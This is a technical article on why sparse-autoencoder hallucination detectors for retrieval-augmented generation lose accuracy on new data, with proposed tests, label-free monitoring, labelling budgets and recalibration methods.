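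There is only partial evidence on how well RAGLens handles noisy retrieval. *CORTEX* reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.891 for RAGLens on HalluRAG, which includes answers written from both relevant and irrelevant passages. But the detectors were trained on the same mixture, and the study doesn't report separate results for the two kinds of passage. There is no score for RAGLens trained on relevant passages and then used with irrelevant ones.

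Yu and colleagues tested this more directly for their dense detector. They started with 400 supported examples per dataset and made three unsupported versions of each, one with contradictions, one with evidence on a similar topic from the wrong source, and one with incomplete evidence. The detector separated the wrong-source cases from supported ones with AUROCs above 0.95. Incomplete evidence was harder to detect, especially on HotpotQA, where the researchers removed one of the two passages needed for the answer and AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. The labels can also be unclear. In one example, the evidence is only that researchers evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, but the answer claims that the therapy reduces mortality. The detector flags this answer, and the paper counts the flag as a false alarm even though the evidence doesn't support the claim.

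Specialised subjects are another gap in the testing of SAE detectors. RAGBench has about 100,000 examples from twelve datasets in five domains. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses two of those datasets, including DelucionQA, which has questions about car manuals and human labels for unsupported answers. Developers could use DelucionQA to test a detector trained on RAGTruth without labelling anything new.

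A change in the prompt could also affect accuracy. Xiong and colleagues don't report what happens when the instructions or the layout of the passages change after training. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment classification with Gemma 2 2B in which an SAE-based method raised F1 by 37 points with one prompt template and by only 3 with another. That method changes the model's behaviour rather than detecting errors, but the gap suggests that results from one template may not carry over to others.

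The RAGLens transfer results are all AUROCs, which don't show whether the cutoff and the predicted probabilities still work on new data. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider tests of both generalisation and calibration stronger evidence for a predictor than good results on held-out data alone. Xiong and colleagues test generalisation but not calibration.

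## Why the detector fails on new data, and how to test for it

RAGLens loses accuracy on some new datasets, but the transfer scores don't show which step of the detector causes the loss. Experiments on other SAEs have demonstrated some of the possible failures. Others follow from how the detector works, but the RAGLens experiments don't measure them.

| Step | What can go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
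| Feature ranking | The chosen features respond to one subject only | Shown for SAE features on a related task |
| Max pooling | The score depends on the answer's length | Follows from the arithmetic; size unknown |
| Shape functions | New values fall outside the training range | Follows from the binning; size unknown |
| SAE | No feature represents a concept in the new text | Shown for other SAEs; effect on RAGLens inferred |
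| Reader model | An update changes the feature values | Shown for fine-tuning; effect on RAGLens inferred |
| Retrieval | Passages are missing or wrong | One example for missing passages; true by definition for wrong ones |
| Cutoff | Errors become rarer or more common | Follows from the arithmetic |

### Features tied to one subject

Xiong and colleagues describe a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, number 40779, that responds to overconfident claims about opening hours, closed days and amenities. News summaries don't contain such claims, but the feature can still affect their scores. Each feature's curve averages roughly zero over the training answers, so a feature that raises the scores of some restaurant descriptions must lower the scores of other answers. Suppose it adds 0.8 to the scores of 30% of the training answers and subtracts 0.34 from the rest. In a system that only summarises news, it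 would subtract 0.34 from every score. Ten such features would subtract 3.4, which lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.03. The answers would stay in the same order, but at the old cutoff the detector would pass almost all of them.

The features that would help on news may also be missing from the list. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues found this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) when they looked for features that show whether a model can answer a question from the passage it is given. They used Gemma 2 and SAEs with about 131,000 features, and chose single features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with answerable and unanswerable questions. The best features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a dense linear probe.

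They then tested the same features on four other datasets. Several features did well on equations, where an unanswerable problem has an unknown variable, but the features did poorly on yes/no questions about passages. The SAE at an earlier layer had good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and questions about celebrities, but they weren't the features selected using SQuAD. Combining more features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The dense probe was also unreliable, and did badly on the celebrity questions.

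RAGLens uses 1,000 features, so it is more likely to include useful ones than a detector with only a few, but it still learns their curves from the training labels. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD, some results became much worse. The unanswerable yes/no questions all came from pairing questions with passages from similar examples, so they covered only one kind. A hallucination dataset with only one kind of error could cause the same problem.

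To check for subject-specific features, a builder can rank all the features separately on each training task and count how many of the top 1,000 appear on every list. Comparing lists from two random halves of the same task shows how much they differ by chance. If the overlap is much smaller between tasks than between halves, many of the features probably depend on the subject.

### Scores that depend on answer length

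Suppose a feature has nothing to do with support and is active on a random 1 token in 1,000. The chance that it is active somewhere in an answer of T tokens is

1 − 0.999^T

which is 9.5% for 100 tokens and 33% for 400. If the unsupported answers in a training set had 400 tokens and the supported ones 100, with equal numbers of each, this feature would contain about 0.06 bits of information about the label. That is more than the luckiest useless feature would be expected to score with 2,515 training answers, so it would probably make the list. With lengths of 200 and 150 tokens, it would contain only about 0.002 bits.

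Pre-activation values have a similar problem. If a feature's values are random noise, the maximum over a 400-token answer exceeds the maximum over a 100-token answer 80% of the time, because the largest of the 500 values is equally likely to be at any position, and 400 of the positions are in the longer answer.

Even small effects can add up over many features. If the values of 1,000 features were independent noise, each feature's maximum would be only about 0.1 standard deviations higher in a 200-token answer than in a 150-token one, but the average of all 1,000 maxima would separate the two lengths almost perfectly. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect, but a classifier could still estimate length fairly well from the pooled values.

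It is reasonable for a detector to depend somewhat on length, because longer answers make more claims. If every sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an error, 19% of four-sentence answers and 56% of sixteen-sentence answers would contain at least one. But a detector that relies on length becomes less accurate when the relation between length and errors changes. In RAGTruth, an example prompt for a business description asks for 100 to 200 words, while one for a news summary asks for at most 78. The descriptions contain errors more than twice as often as the summaries. A detector that learned this pattern would raise too many false alarms on long, careful reports and miss errors in short answers.

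Results for LatentAudit, the dense detector by Yu and colleagues, offer only weak evidence on this point. Using 32 of an answer's most distinctive tokens instead of 8 lowered its AUROC from 0.912 to 0.895 when it took the maximum over them, and from 0.942 to 0.931 when it averaged them. Very short answers caused some of its errors on HotpotQA, because a one-token answer leaves nothing to average.

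To test directly whether the detector responds to length, a builder can take supported answers and append sentences that the context also supports. The labels don't change, and neither do the activations on the original tokens, because the reader model processes text from left to right. Each feature's maximum can therefore only stay the same or rise. If the scores rise steadily as the answers grow, the detector is responding to length. The added sentences should paraphrase the context, since text copied word for word may activate features that lower the score.

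### Values outside the training range

Each shape function has at most 32 bins. In the software that RAGLens uses, a value above the training range gets the contribution of the highest bin, and a value below it gets that of the lowest. This prevents one extreme value from dominating the score. For example, if the highest bin covers values from 2 upwards and adds 1.3, a value of 9 adds 1.3, whereas logistic regression with a weight of 0.6 would add 5.4.

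A feature doesn't help the detector if the new data shifts all of the feature's values. For example, a feature for unsupported numbers might reach 2 in nearly every answer about a company's accounts, because those answers are full of numbers. It would then add 1.3 to the scores of supported and unsupported answers alike and no longer help to tell them apart.

Counting out-of-range values is easy and needs no labels. If a new answer comes from the same source as 2,515 training answers, it has a 1 in 2,516 chance of having the highest value of the whole group on any one feature, and the same chance of having the lowest. With 1,000 features, that makes an average of

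2 × 1,000 / 2,516 ≈ 0.8

out-of-range values per answer. If a new collection of documents averages 20, the detector is often using curves where it had no training data. The baseline depends on the size of the training set. With only 50 training answers, as is probably the case for the Dolly detectors, even familiar data would average 39.

The calculation assumes pre-activation values, which almost never tie. The result should be averaged over several hundred answers, because related features tend to go out of range together. It is best to compare answers of similar length, since longer answers have higher maxima.

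### Concepts the autoencoder lacks

An SAE can only provide the features it learned, and those depend on its training text. To detect prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (Transformer Circuits Thread) trained some of their SAEs with extra biology text to get more accurate biology features. General-purpose SAEs may similarly need extra medical or legal text for use in those fields.

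*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) more directly compares SAEs trained on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) of machine learning papers and astrophysics papers. Only a small subset of features appeared in both SAEs. Some pairs of features, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations", had almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.95) but quite different meanings. A direction can evidently mean different things in different subjects, although this result comes from embeddings rather than activations inside a language model.

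Feature splitting and absorption can also cause the detector to miss hallucinations. For example, a feature for unsupported numbers might be inactive on drug doses because a more specific feature covers them. If doses were rare in the training answers, the detector's 1,000 features probably wouldn't include the specific one, so it could miss unsupported doses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports splitting in SAEs for GPT-2 Small even for concepts with only two values, and cases where a stronger concept hides a weaker one.

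The usual measure of how well an SAE represents new text is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖h_t − h′_t‖² / Σ‖h_t − h̄‖²

Here h_t is the activation at token t, h′_t is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gives an FVU of 0, and always predicting the average gives 1. If the FVU is 0.15 on the training answers and 0.30 on answers about contracts, the SAE loses twice as large a share of the variation on contracts.

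A higher FVU is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the detector will fail. The lost information may be unrelated to whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and a detector that uses pre-activation values doesn't use the reconstruction. A low FVU doesn't guarantee that the detector will work, because the autoencoder can reconstruct a rare concept badly without raising the average error much.

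To find out whether a particular concept is missing, a builder can collect answers with correct and incorrect doses and train both a dense probe and a probe on SAE features to separate them. If only the dense probe works on held-out answers, the activations contain the information but the SAE features don't make it easy to use. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes a further test, for absorption, that looks at cases where a dense probe detects a concept but the concept's main feature is inactive. If another feature is active there and points in nearly the same direction as the probe, it has probably absorbed the concept.

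### Updates to the reader model

Fine-tuning the reader model changes its activations, while the SAE and the classifier stay the same. Several studies have found that an SAE trained on a base model still works after the model has been tuned to follow instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested this on 1,024 responses written by the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Replacing the tuned model's activations with reconstructions from the base model's SAEs increased its prediction error only a little, and almost as little as using SAEs trained on the tuned model. The paper suggests that tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds a few new ones.

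*Llama Scope* (2024) reports an even better result for one SAE in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the SAE's reconstructions increased prediction error by 0.162 in the base model but by only 0.090 in the tuned model. *Llama Scope* also notes that the smaller increase may only mean that the chat tasks were less sensitive to disturbance.

However, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. Even where transfer worked, the SAEs did badly on the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations. These few tokens still matter to RAGLens, because with max pooling one extreme token can set a feature's value for the whole answer. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies a language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, transfer worked in five of the six layers tested but not in the deepest. The middle layers,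 which RAGLens mostly uses, may therefore be safer.

Compression also changes activations. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and found that the original SAEs performed only slightly worse than new ones. They did not test quantisation, a common way to make a model cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer bits.

Most of these results concern reconstruction, but RAGLens needs a feature to have roughly the same value on the same answer before and after the update. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, argues that fine-tuning keeps the old features relevant but changes the distribution of their activations. If so, an SAE could reconstruct the tuned model's activations well even though the detector's curves no longer fit the feature values. Replacing the SAE can cause a similar problem even when the reader stays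 the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the scale of feature values depends on how the SAE normalises its decoder, so two SAEs could represent the same concepts with very different values.

This is one of the easiest failures to test for. A builder can run the same 500 answers through the old and new reader models and compare the scores. Since the text is identical, any difference comes from the update. The comparison needs no new labels and shows how many flags change. Checking the flags on old test answers against their existing labels would show whether the changes are for the worse.

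Better still, the builder can keep the reader model unchanged. The reader doesn't have to be the model that writes the answers, so a company can update its generator and keep an older copy for detection. This requires an extra pass through the older model for each answer. It also doesn't protect against changes in the answers, since a new generator may write at a different length or make different kinds of errors.

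### Missing and wrong documents

When Xiong and colleagues removed the passages in their candy example, the feature for unsupported numbers became less active. If many of the detector's features behave like this, its score could fall when nothing supports the answer. One example isn't enough to establish that, but a larger test would be easy to run. A builder can delete the passages from several hundred prompts and measure how many of the factual answers the detector flags. Without any passages, every factual claim is unsupported, so the detector should pass only refusals, such as "Unable to answer based on given passages".

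A working system shouldn't rely on the detector here. It can check directly whether retrieval returned anything and refuse to answer if it didn't.

Retrieving the wrong document is a separate problem that even a perfect detector would miss. If an employee asks about this year's leave policy, retrieval returns the policy from three years ago, and the model reports it accurately, the detector would pass the answer because the context supports it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for LatentAudit, which checks whether an answer follows the evidence, not whether the evidence is true. If someone plants false documents in the collection, a faithful answer will repeat them. Yu and colleagues suggest accepting only documents with trusted signatures. That would stop a planted document but not an outdated policy, which needs a separate check that the passages are current and address the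 question.

The paper's own test with wrong sources doesn't cover answers that closely follow a wrong document. It replaced the evidence but kept the answer, so the answer no longer matched the text beside it. When retrieval fails in a real system, the model usually has the wrong document before it starts writing and may follow it closely.

### Tests before deployment

The most informative test leaves out one task. RAGTruth has three tasks, so a builder can train on two and test on the third, repeating this for each task. Xiong and colleagues trained on one task at a time, which is harsher than most real uses. Leaving out the structured-data task still leaves 9,792 training answers from all six generators. The ranking, the curves and the cutoff must come from the two training tasks. Leaving out one generator at a time is also worthwhile, because it tests the detector on answers from a model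 absent from its training data while keeping the documents and labelling rules the same.

Two other classifiers should go through the same tests. One uses only the number of tokens in the answer, and the other is a dense probe that learns which tokens to weight. Suppose RAGLens's AUROC drops from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.66 on a new one:

- If length alone reaches 0.65 on the new task, RAGLens may have little to offer there beyond length.
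- If the dense probe stays at 0.80, the reader model's activations still contain a useful signal, and the problem probably lies in the SAE, the pooling or the curves.
- If the dense probe also drops to 0.66, the cause may be the labels, the reader model or a new kind of error, and changing the SAE is less likely to help.

To measure how well the detector works apart from answer length, the builder pairs each unsupported answer with a supported answer to the same task whose length differs by at most 10%. The share of pairs in which the unsupported answer scores higher is an AUROC with most of the effect of length removed. With 200 pairs and a result near 0.80, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.

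In the next test, the builder edits the retrieved passages for 300 supported answers, changing one fact in the first copy so that it contradicts the answer, and an unrelated fact in the second copy by about the same amount. The score should rise after the first edit and barely change after the second. A detector that reacts only to the mention of outdoor seating, for example, will give the answer about the same score in both copies. If both edits raise the score equally often, the detector may be reacting to signs of editing rather than to the contradiction. Induced errors are easier to detect than natural ones, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the detector will work well in use, but a bad result is a strong reason not to deploy it.

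All of these tests should use the real system's prompt format. Heindrich and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues as evidence that even formatting differences between the training data for the model, the SAE and the probe can reduce accuracy.

### Monitoring without labels

Once the detector is running, a builder can track the flag rate, the typical answer length, the number of out-of-range values and the FVU each week without labelling anything. Tracking them separately for each task helps, because a change in the mix of tasks would otherwise look like a change in the detector.

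With 2,000 answers a week and a flag rate of 27%, chance alone moves the rate by about one percentage point. A jump to 31% is therefore a real change, but the flag rate doesn't reveal its cause. If r is the share of unsupported answers that the detector catches (its recall), f is the share of supported answers that it wrongly flags and π is the share of all answers that are unsupported, then

flag rate = rπ + f(1 − π)

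Rearranging gives an estimate of the error rate:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

For a detector with r = 0.76 and f = 0.24, a flag rate of 30% implies that about 12% of answers are unsupported. If f has risen unnoticed to 0.28, the same flag rate implies only about 4%. The estimate is useful only while r and f are known, and a shift in the data can change them.

Even if r and f stay the same, a larger share of the flags at a fixed cutoff are false alarms when errors become rarer. If a team gets a better generator, its reviewers may stop trusting the flags even though the detector hasn't changed.

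### How many answers to label

Only labelled answers from the real system can show how well the detector works there. If the detector catches a share r of n unsupported answers, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With r = 0.80 and n = 100, this is 0.078, or about eight percentage points. The 100 have to be unsupported answers, and a random sample must be much larger to contain that many:

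| Share of answers that are unsupported | Random answers needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 250 |
| 14% | about 700 |
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

If two annotators each spend five minutes on each answer, labeling 2,000 answers takes about 330 hours of work. Even then, you can detect only large drops. A fall in recall from 80% to 70% between two samples of this size would be less than two standard errors.

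Labeling only flagged answers is enough to estimate the share of flags that are right. If that share is about 14%, a sample of 75 flagged answers estimates it to within eight points. Finding the errors that the detector missed requires labeling many passed answers as well, because these errors are rare. With a 5% error rate and the detector above, only about 16 in 1,000 passed answers are unsupported.

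Optimizing the split between flagged and passed answers barely reduces the labeling needed to estimate recall. The best split of 2,000 labels is about 480 flagged answers and 1,520 passed ones, while a random sample would contain about 530 and 1,470. Using the detector's score to choose answers should help more. Missed errors are probably most common just below the cutoff, so a builder can label a larger share of those answers and give each one less weight in the estimate. If the builder labels half the answers in that range and one in twenty elsewhere, the weights are 2 and 20. The builder must still label some of the lowest-scoring answers, because a shift may have put errors there.

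A language model could also screen the answers the detector passed, and people could then label everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the estimate of recall would be too high, because it would leave out errors that both the detector and the language model missed.

### Recalibrating and retraining

The cheapest repair changes only the probabilities. A builder takes the detector's probability p for each labelled answer from the real system and fits two numbers, a and b:

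ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p′ is the corrected probability, a adjusts for errors being rarer or more common, and b makes the probabilities less extreme if the detector is overconfident. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the answers in the same order, so it improves the cutoff but can't improve the AUROC.

LatentAudit suggests that a simple detector needs few labels. With 50 labelled examples to fit its projection from text to activations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.912 on PubMedQA. This rose to 0.942 with 200 examples and only 0.943 with 1,000. But half of those examples were unsupported, while a random sample of 200 answers with a 5% error rate would include only about ten.

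If the detector puts answers in the wrong order, the next step is to refit the curves on the old and new labels together, which takes little computing. Ranking the features again is riskier with a small sample, because hundreds of useless features can score well by chance. With only a few hundred new labels, it's probably safer to keep the old feature list or to rank on the combined data.

Repairing the SAE takes more compute but may need no new labels. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that fine-tuning a Mistral 7B SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model made it competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The same approach might adapt an SAE to medical or legal text, though the experiment tested a new version of the model rather than a new kind of text. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen,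 Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used a linear map plus a constant to transfer an SAE's weights from a small model to a larger one, which could help when the reader model is replaced. Starting from the transferred weights can cut the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by about half.

The old labels remain valid when the reader model or SAE changes, because they describe the answer and its context, not the activations. Rebuilding the detector only requires running the same labelled answers through the new reader model and SAE.

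Answers used for recalibration or retraining can't also be used as an independent test. If half of a 2,000-answer sample is used for retraining, the other half contains only about 50 unsupported answers at a 5% error rate, which raises the margin of error on recall from 8 percentage points to 11.
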